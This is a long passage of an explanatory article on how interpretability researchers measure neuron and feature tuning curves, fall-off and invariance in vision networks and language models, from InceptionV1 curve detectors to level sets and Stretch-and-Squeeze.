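The 2020 study of InceptionV1's curve neurons started with photographs that strongly activated one of the ten in layer 3b. The researchers rotated the photographs in steps and recorded all ten neurons together to get a joint tuning curve. Each neuron's activation formed a Gaussian-like bump around its preferred orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how one neuron gradually stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation began.

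An image chosen for one neuron activated the others when rotated by the right amount, which is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated copies of the same thing. Ten neurons spaced evenly around a circle would be 36 degrees apart. If each had the 35-degree width of the Gaussian example, the response curves of neighboring neurons would cross at about half their maximum. The real neurons are less evenly spaced and leave some gaps.

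Rotating a photograph can't show what the shared feature is, however, because everything in the photograph turns together. In a photograph of a clock, the numerals and hands turn with the rim. Researchers also can't easily change the radius of a curve in a photograph while keeping everything else the same. So the team drew curves from scratch, as physiologists had done when they looked for curve-detecting neurons in the brain.

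### Drawn curves

The drawings varied in orientation and curvature, and a heatmap showed a neuron's activation for every combination of the two. The best of these simple drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset, and their orientation and curvature matched those of the neuron's feature visualization. Olah and colleagues put the preferred radius at around 60 pixels.

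How far a neuron's response appears to fall depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a neuron peaks at 24 standard deviations above average and follows the Gaussian example. Thirty degrees from the peak, it has lost 86% of its response, so it looks nearly silent on a plot scaled to its maximum. But its activation is still about three standard deviations above average, which is strong compared with its responses to ordinary photographs.

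The active region of the heatmap was roughly a triangle, narrow for gentle curves and wide for tight ones, because a tighter arc of the same length spans more orientations. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians, so a 60-pixel arc turns through 14 degrees if its radius is 240 pixels, 57 degrees if it is 60 and 115 degrees if it is 30. The middle of the tightest arc can face 40 degrees away from the preferred orientation while another part of the arc matches it. The range of curve orientations in a shape grows from none for a straight line to all of them for a full circle.

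The triangle also shows why measuring one property at a time isn't always enough. Models of tuning often treat the response to two properties as the product of two separate tuning curves, as *Parsimony, exhaustivity and balanced detection in neocortex* does for orientation and stripe spacing. The curve neurons' width in orientation changes with curvature, whereas in such a product it would stay the same. Two separate plots would not have shown this.

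The researchers then varied the drawings in other ways, including filled shapes and different colors. The results supported what the photographs had suggested, that the neurons are largely invariant to color and lighting. But Olah and colleagues report that the neurons respond more when the two sides of the curve differ in color, and slightly more when short lines cross the boundary at right angles. The particular colors make little difference, so a test that swapped them but always kept the two sides different would miss this preference for contrast.

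### From angles to curves

The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, which raised doubt about whether they detect curves specifically. They also respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, and a straight edge is the limit of a curve as its radius grows. Perhaps they respond to any shape with an edge at the right orientation, including curves.

The team couldn't test every possible shape, so they chose angles as a test case. An angle has two straight sides that meet at a corner, so it can have edges at the right orientations without any smooth bend. On a heatmap like the one for curves, the activations formed two lines. Along each line, one side of the angle matched the tangent of the preferred curve. Activation was strongest where the lines met, at the angle that most resembled the curve.

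Another series of stimuli changed gradually from angles into curves. The strongest activation rose with each step, and the space between the two lines filled in until it became the triangle seen for arcs. If any edge at the right orientation had been enough to activate the neuron, rounding the corner should have made little difference.

In the same series, the neuron responds somewhat to an angle with one matching side, more to an angle with two, and most to a smooth arc, so there is no sharp boundary between curves and everything else. The name "curve detector" accurately describes the stimuli that activate the neuron most, but over its whole range it responds to edges near a particular orientation, and more strongly the better they join into an arc.

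### Comparing layers and families

Heatmaps take up too much space for comparing dozens of neurons, so the researchers introduced the radial tuning curve. It plots the stimulus's orientation as an angle and the neuron's activation as the distance from the center. A narrowly tuned neuron appears as a thin petal, and a family of neurons that covers every orientation surrounds the center with petals.

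The researchers drew these plots for four consecutive layers. In the first two, the curve neurons had a main petal and a faint one 180 degrees away, which the researchers called an echo. The echoes had disappeared in the third layer, 3b. In the fourth, a neuron that seemed to detect upward-facing curves also responded at two other angles. The plot didn't show why, but photographs showed that the neuron was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. A tuning curve shows only how the response varies among the stimuli that the researcher thought to draw.

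The plot for 3b had two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, partly explained the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the drawn-curve test on SAE features and found some that closely matched the known neurons and others that filled gaps between them. One double-curve neuron broke down mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity, the double-curve feature's maximum activation shrank and those of the single-curve features grew, so the double-curve feature may be an SAE error. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

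Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the neurons and the SAE features each capture only a narrow part of one larger structure. They trained an SAE variant that uses blocks of several directions in place of single directions. One block was active for drawn curves at every orientation, and the pattern of activity within it indicated the orientation. As a curve made a full turn, 59% of the variation in the block followed a pattern with one cycle, 18% a pattern with two cycles, and 12% a pattern with three. The two-cycle pattern is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues suggest that this pattern explains why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

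On this view, a width of 35 degrees describes the neuron that someone chose to measure and need not match any division the network makes among curves. The tuning curve is still correct for that neuron, but a narrow tuning curve doesn't show that the network represents each orientation separately.

The way researchers summarize their data can also change the width of a tuning curve. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) made radial tuning curves for vision transformers using images with curves in every patch, keeping the highest activation at each angle across all positions and curvatures. The resulting tuning curve can't be narrower than the one for the curvature that activates the feature most, and it will be wider if tight arcs activate the feature over a wider range of angles, as they do in InceptionV1.

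### Small changes with large effects

The triangles of activation on the curve neurons' heatmaps contained thin streaks, which the researchers called wisps. Across these streaks, a tiny change in orientation or curvature can change the activation sharply, and some changes that a person could barely see shifted it by several standard deviations. The researchers also saw this problem outside curve neurons, as early as the network's second layer, in neurons that detect simple stripes and edges.

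A neuron can respond across a broad range of orientations and still be sensitive to small changes. Its response changes gradually with orientation when averaged over several degrees, but jumps around that average from one drawing to the next. Suppose the jumps are three standard deviations in size. At a peak of 24 standard deviations above normal, a jump changes the response by an eighth, and the neuron still fires strongly. At the edge of the range, where the average response may be only three standard deviations above normal, the same jump could double the response or eliminate it. The limits of a neuron's range are therefore harder to locate than its peak.

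Part of the jaggedness may come from the grid on which the network samples an image. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) moved shapes across the field of view of units in AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. In one layer, the similarity between responses at the center and those elsewhere dipped and recovered every eight pixels, matching the spacing of the sampling grid at an earlier stage. That result concerns position in a different network, so it only suggests a possible cause for the wisps.

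Whatever causes the jumps, large steps between stimuli can miss them. Mohan and colleagues' stimuli were 5 degrees apart, fine enough to measure half-widths of 15 degrees or more but too coarse to show a streak one degree wide. Smoothing a curve or fitting a Gaussian to it also removes the jumps. This is reasonable for measuring the overall fall-off, but a smooth published curve is then no evidence that the neuron is stable. Orientation and curvature are also only two of the ways an image can change, and the researchers who studied curves expected that altering many pixels at once would reveal worse weaknesses.

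### Do drawings predict the response to photographs?

Few things in the photographs InceptionV1 was trained on look like a clean arc on a plain background. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether such simple stimuli show how neurons respond to natural images. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* argues that relying on a few simple stimuli, as is conventional, is inadequate, because neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to natural images in ways their responses to stripes would not predict. In mice, *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas* found that some neurons respond more strongly to natural scenes and others to stripes.

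A neuron's response to the same feature can change with the surroundings. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) used responses to natural images to identify the feature each cortical neuron represented, then measured the neuron's response to that feature in natural images and in random patterns. "Complex" cells, which respond to an edge regardless of its exact position, were markedly more sensitive to their feature in natural images, but "simple" cells, whose response depends on the edge's position, were not.

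Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet 51 simple white shapes on black, at up to eight rotations each, for a total of 362 stimuli. They fitted each unit's responses with a product of two Gaussians, one for how sharply the outline bends and one for where on the outline the bend occurs. They then took the best-fitting units whose preferences also stayed consistent when the shapes moved, and looked at which of 50,000 photographs activated them most.

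In an early layer, a good fit could be misleading. The model fit one unit's responses to the shapes with a correlation of 0.78, indicating a preference for a sharp point at the upper left. In photographs, however, the unit responded to lines at a particular orientation, whether or not they were part of an object's outline. It had responded to pointed shapes because they had long edges at that orientation. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but different shapes activated it most, so its preferences also depended on position.

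The drawings did better in the middle layers, where the photographs that activated these units often contained an object boundary of the kind the model described, such as the rounded lower edge of a dog's paw. Units in the last layers still consistently preferred some shapes over others, but responded weakly to them. For the ten units per layer that best matched the model, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in the second to fourth layers, four to five times in the sixth and seventh, and more than eight times in the eighth. Pospisil and colleagues suspect that the late units combine shape with texture, color and background.

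The ratios somewhat overstate the gap, because the best of 50,000 photographs would tend to drive a neuron harder than the best of 362 shapes even if both kinds of image were equally effective on average. That advantage applies in every layer, so it can't easily explain why the ratio grows with depth.

Drawings work comparatively well for testing curve neurons, which sit in a fairly early layer and respond to drawn arcs about as strongly as to anything else. Photographs sampled by activation level also follow the same order as the drawings, from clear curves down to imperfect ones, so the drawings predict how real images rank by activation. They are less reliable for predicting the exact width of the neuron's range in a cluttered photograph, where other edges can raise or lower its activation.

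### Curve neurons built by hand

The heatmaps show what the neurons do but not how they do it. The curve researchers studied the weights and proposed a mechanism. Early neurons detect short edges, and later ones combine them into lines and small curves. A curve neuron in 3b has positive weights for lines and small curves arranged along its preferred arc, so each matching stretch adds to the total. Curves facing the opposite way inhibit it. This would explain why one side of an angle produces part of the response and why a rounder shape produces more.

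*Curve Circuits* (2021) tests its account of the mechanism with a new network whose weights were set by a handwritten program, not copied from InceptionV1. On the same drawings, the hand-built neurons respond approximately as InceptionV1's do across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test because the whole heatmap has to come out right, including the fall-off on every side. A mistaken account could easily have put the peak in the right place but got the width wrong.

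The match shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the tuning, but the natural neurons may also do other things. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that InceptionV1's curve neurons have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and that their evidence doesn't rule out the neurons also responding to a second, rare kind of stimulus. The hand-built neurons are also less robust to color and texture than the natural ones. Two sets of neurons can therefore have similar tuning curves for plain drawings but differ in how well they detect curves in photographs.

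## How is fall-off measured in a language model?

Text has no property like orientation, which researchers can vary by a fixed amount while holding everything else constant. They can rotate a drawn curve by five degrees without changing its radius or color, but replacing "warm" with "hot" changes the spelling, the tokens and the sentences in which the word usually appears. Researchers therefore choose tasks whose inputs vary by a numerical quantity, such as a sum, a position in a line or a year. They run every value through the model and record the activation for each, which gives a tuning curve like a vision neuron's, or a heatmap if two quantities vary.

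A sweep of the whole numbers from 0 to 99 can include every value, while a test of orientation in 5-degree steps can miss a narrow response that falls between two steps.

### Grids of arithmetic problems

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues drew such heatmaps for neurons in several language models. They gave Meta's Llama 3 8B prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and recorded each neuron's activation at the equals sign, just before the model produces its answer. Each heatmap showed one neuron's activation for every pair of operands, the two numbers in the problem. One neuron was highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others responded when an operand fell in a certain range or was even.

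The team identified several kinds of pattern by eye, then wrote a program to match neurons to them. The program compared the prompts that activated a neuron most with the prompts that fit a pattern, and accepted a match if the overlap was above 0.6. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations. The labels are less informative than the heatmaps because the program relies on the neuron's strongest inputs and allows considerable mismatch.

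Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on most problems whose first number is even, but not on 226 − 68. The name "even first number" therefore has imperfect sensitivity, and a heatmap shows where the misses are. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type should help with by an average of only 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The drop was limited partly because of such misses and partly because several types of neuron contribute to each answer.

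In 2025, researchers at Anthropic made similar heatmaps, called operand plots, for transcoder features in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each plot shows a feature's response to all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b running from 0 to 99, including the prompts where the response is zero. The shape of the plot shows which changes to a and b leave the feature's response unchanged.

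| Shape on the plot | What the feature responds to | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical band | The approximate size of one operand | The other operand |
| Diagonal band | The approximate size of the sum | How the sum divides between the operands |
| Lattice of points ten apart | The final digits of both operands | The tens digits |
| Diagonal lines ten apart | The final digit of the sum | The tens digits, and how the sum divides between the operands |

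In this small made-up example of a lattice, the rows give the first number, the columns give the second, and each cell gives the feature's activation.

| | 8 | 9 | 10 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **6** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **7** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **15** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **16** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **17** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

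The feature has an activation of 1 on 6 + 9. Adding 10 to either number leaves the activation at 1, so the feature ignores the tens digits. Adding 1 to either number reduces the activation to 0, so the final digits matter. The problem 7 + 8 has the same answer as 6 + 9 but doesn't activate the feature, so the feature isn't responding to the answer.

All four problems that activate the feature have answers ending in 5. Someone who saw only those problems might well name it "answer ends in 5", and the name would have perfect specificity. But 12 of the 36 problems in the grid have answers ending in 5, and the feature fires on only four of them, so the name's sensitivity is 33%. If the pattern continued over the full grid from 0 to 99, the feature would fire on 100 of the 1,000 problems whose answers end in 5, a sensitivity of 10%.

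Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. On 36 + 59, it activates features for sums ending in 5, while other features that respond to broad ranges estimate the sum at about 92. Together, these features lead the model to answer 95.

The way a feature adds up its inputs helps explain why a model would need such a lattice. If information about the two numbers arrives separately, the pre-activation is the sum of one part that depends on a and another that depends on b:

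z(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

It follows that

z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

If a feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature therefore also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose answers are 4 and 6. This means a single step from the separate numbers can't produce a feature that fires on every way of making 5 and nothing else. The lattice is possible in one step, because 6 + 19 and 16 + 9 activate the feature along with 6 + 9 and 16 + 19. A long, narrow diagonal line on an operand plot is a sign that an earlier step has combined the two numbers.

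### Character counts

The operands in a sum are written in the prompt, but a model may also have to track a number that doesn't appear in the text. Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. To predict the next line break, a model has to track how many characters have passed since the last one, even though it receives tokens of varying length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

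Researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones at a maximum width of 15 characters, then 20, and so on up to 150. They then averaged each feature's activation over all tokens with the same character count, which is the number of characters from the last line break through the end of the current token. The features came from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns from several layers at once.

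The activations of ten features varied smoothly and strongly with the character count. One feature fired between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. At most counts two features were active, so their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either activation alone.

The ranges also widen as the count grows. If ten features cover 150 counts, with two features covering each count, their ranges add up to about 300 characters, or 30 each on average. The two ranges above are only about 20 characters wide, so some of the others must be considerably wider. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to how animals perceive numbers, less precisely as the numbers get larger.

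Some of the tuning curve's width may come from errors in the model's count. Linear classifiers trained to read the count from an early layer had a typical error of about 5 characters. If the model overestimates the count on some texts and underestimates it on others, the tuning curve averaged over texts can be wider than the feature's response to the model's own estimate.

An average can also hide differences between texts. A feature that averages half its maximum may fire at half strength on every text or at full strength on half of them. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that all fired at character counts between about 20 and 45. One did so whatever the line width, another fired more on long lines, and the third fired more near the end of the line. Character count alone would have made these features look much more alike than they are. The researchers could tell them apart because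 they also varied the line width, just as the curve neurons' triangular response appeared only when orientation and curvature varied together.

Crosscoders of different sizes produced very similar ranges, so the ranges don't seem to be an accident of one crosscoder. The model also uses the count to predict line breaks. Its predictions changed when the researchers replaced the part of its internal vectors that represents the count with the average for a different count.

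Gurnee and colleagues could not tell these features apart by reading their top-activating inputs. Dozens initially seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the differences became clear only with artificially wrapped text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* uses the same line-wrapping setup on openly available models and compares the measured responses with automatically written descriptions to find cases where the descriptions fail.

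### Years, brackets and the size of numbers

Researchers have since varied other quantities. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) filled a text template with different years and recorded the activations of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the five types of SAE they trained had some features that fired at ten-year intervals, following the year's final digit, and others that followed the decade.

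A feature that follows the final digit of a year peaks once per decade. Its top-activating inputs might include 1907, 1947 and 1987, but these wouldn't show whether 1948 produces a weaker response or none. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that any one feature gives only a narrow view of a quantity such as the year, and that researchers should interpret such features as a group.

They also looked for groups without choosing a quantity in advance, by finding features that tended to fire together or to exclude one another. This recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. But to measure fall-off by drawing a tuning curve for political bias or sentiment, someone must first arrange sentences on a scale. Its steps may not be equal, so the same response could look narrow or wide depending on who made the scale.

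In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They compared bracket depth (how many brackets enclose a token), indentation in Python code, the row of a table, and the size of a number in powers of ten. For each quantity, they examined the 20 SAE features whose average activation varied most, among those active on more than 5% of tokens. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its activation rose or fell more or less steadily. The table gives the number out of 20 at the layer with the most selective features.

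| Quantity | Number of values | Selective, 2B model | Monotonic, 2B model | Selective, 9B model | Monotonic, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 11 | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table row | 15 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Size of number | 9 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Bracket depth gave the clearest results. In the smaller model, one feature fired sharply at depth 0, another rose with depth, and a third peaked at the greatest depth. The tuning curves for the size of a number were erratic.

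Counts of selective features are hard to compare between quantities. If the mean is an average over the n possible values, a selective feature must have more than 3/n of its summed response at its peak. That threshold is 50% for indentation but only 20% for table rows, so the test is much stricter for indentation. The erratic shape of the curves is better evidence that number size lacks an orderly set of features than the absence of monotonic features. That absence doesn't show disorder, because the character-count features are orderly even though many of them rise and then fall.

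Even that may partly reflect the surrounding text. Bassi and Tomar took their numbers from web pages, where a four-digit number is often a year and a seven-digit one may be a population or a sum of money, so the subject changes with the size of the number. A template, as in the test with years, can keep the surrounding words the same while the number changes.

### Beyond the template

Keeping the words fixed makes a tuning curve easier to interpret, but the curve then describes the response only for those words. The operand plot for the feature that responds to final digits 6 and 9 includes every problem from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, but the Anthropic researchers also found the feature active in ordinary text, in astronomical measurements, a table of business costs and academic references.

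In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature fired where the model was about to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding the volume number to the year before that gives 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the model was again adding numbers that end in 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The operand plot was correct, but it did not show that the feature would also respond to a list of references.

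A single sweep can also lead researchers to misname a feature. The Gemma feature that fired sharply at bracket depth 0 was also among the top features for other quantities, where it again responded mainly to the value 0. From the bracket sweep alone, it looks like a detector for tokens outside any brackets. Bassi and Tomar's broader description, the beginning of a structure, fits the combined results better.

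Unusual text can interfere with the model's count of characters in a line. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into a prompt without changing the length of the line. In files that record changes to code, these characters can mark a new place to start counting. Parts of the model that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@", which disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect. The experiment measured the model's predictions rather than the tuning curves of the ten features, but it gives a reason to doubt that ranges measured in ordinary prose would stay the same in code.

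Nikankin and colleagues also used only problems whose operands and answers were whole numbers up to 1,000, each of which Llama 3 8B treats as a single token. They note that results might differ for a model that splits numbers into separate digits.

Repeating a sweep with several wordings would show whether the tuning curve keeps its shape. For example, "What is 36 plus 59?" could test the same feature as "calc: 36+59=". A researcher can run every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 in each wording, but can't list every possible wording.

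## How much can an image change without changing the neuron's response?

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's response changes as a researcher varies one chosen property of the image. Researchers can also look for all the ways an image can change without changing the response. Early tests still used a short list of changes, such as shifts and rotations, and reduced the result to one number.

### The invariance score

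Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, compared how often a neuron fires on altered versions of its preferred inputs with how often it fires on random ones. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Show the network random inputs and give each neuron its own threshold, set so that 1% of these inputs exceed it. In this test, "firing" means exceeding that threshold, not exceeding zero. The share of random inputs on which the neuron fires is its global firing rate, G.
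2. Find inputs that activate the neuron almost as strongly as possible.
3. Transform each of them by small amounts, such as a few degrees of rotation, and record the share of the transformed inputs on which the neuron still fires. This share is the local firing rate, L.
4. Divide to get the score, S = L / G.

Suppose a researcher takes 20 strongly activating image patches and rotates each to 25 angles, from -12 to 12 degrees. If the neuron fires on 300 of the 500 results, L is 60%. With G at 0.01, the score is 0.60 / 0.01 = 60, and a neuron that fires on all 500 would get the maximum of 100. Dividing by G lowers the score of neurons that also fire often on random inputs. A neuron that fired on all 500 patches and on half of all random inputs would score 2.

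Neurons that respond very differently to rotation can all score 60. One might fire on all 20 patches up to 7 degrees of rotation and on none beyond that (20 × 15 = 300). Another might fire on ten patches at every angle and on the other ten only within 2 degrees (10 × 25 + 10 × 5 = 300). The score measures tolerance more than strict invariance, because it counts a response just above the threshold the same as one at the peak, so a neuron can get the maximum score even if rotation greatly reduces its activation.

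Goodfellow and colleagues ran the test on striped patterns and on videos of natural scenes, treating the five frames before and after each frame as its transformed versions. Video let them include changes that are hard to draw, such as an object turning in depth. Among single-layer networks, one trained without constraints scored 25.88 and the best scored 32.41, meaning their neurons kept firing on roughly 26% and 32% of the nearby frames. Adding layers of the same kind raised the scores only modestly. These networks were small by current standards, so the definition of the score remains more useful than the results.

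### Tuning landscapes and level sets

The invariance score covers only the transformations researchers test. To include the rest, they treat the neuron's activation as a function f(x) over all possible images x. This function is called the neuron's tuning landscape, and its height at each point is the activation. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, describe classic tuning curves as slices through such a landscape.

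A level set contains all the images that give the same activation c:

Ω_c = { x : f(x) = c }

A level set contains all the images that produce the same response from a neuron. Moving along a level set changes the image but not the response, so the level sets together contain all of the neuron's invariances, including those no one has named.

Level sets are also very large. If images can vary in d independent ways, a level set usually has d − 1 dimensions, so it is a curve when d is 2 and has 4,095 dimensions when d is 4,096. Finding that a neuron has some invariance is therefore unsurprising. Even a neuron that compares every image with a single template has invariances, because many different images are equally far from the template. The informative measurements are how far a level set extends and what the images on it look like.

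### Contour maps from the visual cortex

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, traced level sets in recordings from monkey V1 (the primary visual cortex), V4 and, later in the pathway, the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT). They used an image generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture, with small changes in the code making small changes in the picture. They first used an evolutionary search to adjust the code and raise a neuron's firing rate as far as possible. They then showed the monkey a grid of images around the best one, fitted a smooth surface to the responses and drew contours on it at 21 levels.

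In the 90 maps, the contour close to the peak was usually a single closed loop. At lower levels, it ran off the edge of the map or broke up, as contours do when there are several peaks. The contour tended to remain a single loop down to lower levels in PIT than in V1, which suggests that PIT neurons have more isolated peaks. But each map shows only two dimensions of the landscape, so peaks that look separate may be connected in other dimensions.

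One PIT neuron's best image was a round, red-pink object. The neuron's level set at 80% of its maximum response formed a loop around the peak. Along this loop, the object's hue went through nearly the whole color circle while its shape stayed about the same. The neuron also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, so calling it a "red ball neuron" based on its best image would have been too narrow. Wang and Ponce picked this striking case from many maps, so it doesn't show how often level sets are this easy to describe.

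### Searching for the nearest and farthest images

In an artificial network, researchers can search a level set without drawing a map. Wang and Ponce studied a version of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that had learned from images altered to cause mistakes. Such training makes a network robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes. For each unit, they first found the image x* that activated it most. They then looked for a code z whose image G(z) minimized

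|f(G(z)) − c| + β × D(G(z), x*)

The first term keeps the activation close to the target c. In the second term, D is LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network. With β = 5, the search looks for the image closest to x* at the target activation, and with β = −5, it looks for the farthest. A local search starts at x*, while a global search starts from a random code.

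They sampled 60 units in each of six layers. For each unit, they ran the search 40 times at each of 11 activation levels under each of five conditions, two of which ignored distance, for a total of 792,000 runs. Two ratios summarize the results.

The global-to-local ratio divides the average distance reached from random starts by the average distance reached from the peak, when both searches try to get as far away as possible. The ratio was above 1 in every layer, averaging 1.53 and 1.62 in two middle layers and more in later ones. Wang and Ponce conclude that the level sets generally consist of separate pieces around separate peaks. This assumes that a search can reach every part of a connected piece. If local searches sometimes get stuck, the ratio will exceed 1 even when a continuous path exists. The result still shows that a search around one peak misses very different images with the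 same activation.

The maximum-to-minimum ratio compares how far from the peak the farthest and nearest images are that a local search finds at the same activation. A ratio of 1 would mean that the response falls equally fast in every direction. In the network's second-to-last layer, the ratio averaged 1.77, which Wang and Ponce call "surprisingly close to 1". They conclude that the response around a peak falls at a similar rate whichever way the image changes.

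That reading is generous. Near a smooth peak, the loss of activation Δ at distance r is approximately

Δ = ½ × k × r²

where k is the curvature in a given direction. The distance at which the activation has fallen by Δ is then √(2Δ/k), so the ratio of distances is the square root of the ratio of curvatures. Squaring 1.77 gives about 3.1. An image change that costs 10% of the activation in the flattest direction would cost about 31% in the steepest. Even if the activation fell in a straight line, the steepest direction would cost 77% more than the flattest. The true ratio may also be higher, because a search that misses the nearest or farthest image makes it look smaller. The comparison between layers is more convincing: units in the middle layers had much larger ratios, with some directions in which the image could change a great deal at little cost.

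### Stretch-and-squeeze

Wang and Ponce's network search may not work for a brain, because researchers can't calculate how each change to an image will affect a real neuron. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze that needs only the measured responses. It stretches the distance between a new image and a reference image while squeezing the difference between their activations:

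1. Choose a unit and a reference image, usually the one that activates the unit most.
2. Choose where to measure the distance between images. This can be in the pixels or in the activations of an earlier layer.
3. Draw 50 random codes and turn them into images with a generator.
4. For each image, record its distance from the reference and how far the unit's activation differs from the reference activation.
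5. Rank the images. One image beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Images that no other image beats form the top group, called a Pareto front, and removing them reveals the next group. Within a group, images with an activation closer to the reference rank higher.
6. Use the best 30% to decide where to draw the next 50 codes.
7. Repeat for up to 500 rounds. Stop early if at least 90% of the images activate the unit as strongly as the best of 1.2 million photographs.

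The ranking in step 5 doesn't require choosing how to weigh distance against activation, as Wang and Ponce's search does with β. Both goals are necessary. When they optimized for distance alone, the images moved away from the reference but barely activated the unit. Optimizing for activation alone produced images that activated the unit but were no farther from the reference than the random starting images.

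The main test used 77 output units of a robust ResNet-50, each representing a category such as "cup". The images were an average pixel distance of 271 from the reference, while activation fell by 34%. Each image has 150,528 color values between 0 and 1, so the largest possible distance, from all black to all white, is √150,528, or about 388. A distance of 271 means a typical value shifted by 70% of its range. Two photographs from the same category are only about 142 apart. Rotating, shifting or resizing the reference changed fewer pixels, but the most extreme of these changes reduced activation much more.

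The 34% drop, which Tausani and colleagues call minor, means that the response is not strictly invariant. However, the reference is an unusually demanding standard because it was optimized to activate the unit more than a photograph would. About 63% of the runs ended without meeting the stopping rule, and even in those the images averaged 85% of the best photograph's activation.

The team also ran the reverse search, for small image changes with a large effect on the unit. At a distance of only 72, the activation fell by 111%, to below zero. A change about four times as large in another direction left two-thirds of the response intact, so no single distance marks the point where the unit stops responding.

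The images changed in different ways depending on where the team measured distance. Increasing the distance in pixel space mostly altered brightness and contrast, while increasing it in a middle layer altered texture and color. Increasing it in a late layer altered the viewpoint or produced several copies of the object.

### Can people recognize the images?

If a "cup" unit responds strongly to an image in which no one sees a cup, the unit is less specific than its name suggests. To check for this, Tausani and colleagues generated images from photographs in 12 categories and showed them to 25 people. Participants saw each image for 50 milliseconds, followed by random noise, and then chose one of the 12 categories.

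People recognized the robust network's images more often than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. Recognition fell for the robust network as the stretching moved from pixels to deeper layers, whereas the ordinary network's images were easier to recognize when stretched in late layers than in pixels. People recognized the robust network's most activating images about as well as real photographs, so testing only those images would not have shown that its units also respond to images people find harder to recognize. The brief display may exaggerate the difficulty, since people might recognize some images after a longer look.

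Six other ordinary networks took the same 12-way test. They also classified metamers, which are images made to match a photograph's activations throughout a chosen layer as closely as possible. Stretch-and-Squeeze instead searches for the most distant image that keeps one unit active. The table gives the networks' average accuracy.

| Network that produced the images | Where the method measured distance | Stretch-and-Squeeze images | Metamers |
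|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pixels | 40% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Middle layer | 48% | 94% |
| Ordinary | Late layer | 78% | 31% |
| Robust | Pixels | 84% | 100% |
| Robust | Middle layer | 72% | 100% |
| Robust | Late layer | 72% | 99% |

The robust network's late-layer invariances look almost perfectly aligned with those of other networks when tested with metamers, but more than a quarter of the images fail when the test uses Stretch-and-Squeeze. In that layer, the metamers were an average distance of 8 from their photographs and the stretched images 406, compared with 239 between two photographs of the same category. A unit's response can therefore look sensible for images close to an example but much less sensible for images far from it.

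The ordinary network's 31% is less reliable because the search did not match the activations closely. The late-layer activations for its metamers were a distance of 357 from those for the original photographs, almost as far as those for another photograph of the same category (385).

Stretch-and-Squeeze also works on units inside the network, whose features have no labels in advance. Comparing several results for one unit shows which part of the image stays the same and which parts can vary. The team designed the method for living brains but has so far tested it only on artificial networks. In a simulation of sparse recordings, measuring distance with only 100 of a layer's units produced images similar to those from the whole layer.

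### Varying invariances proposed in words

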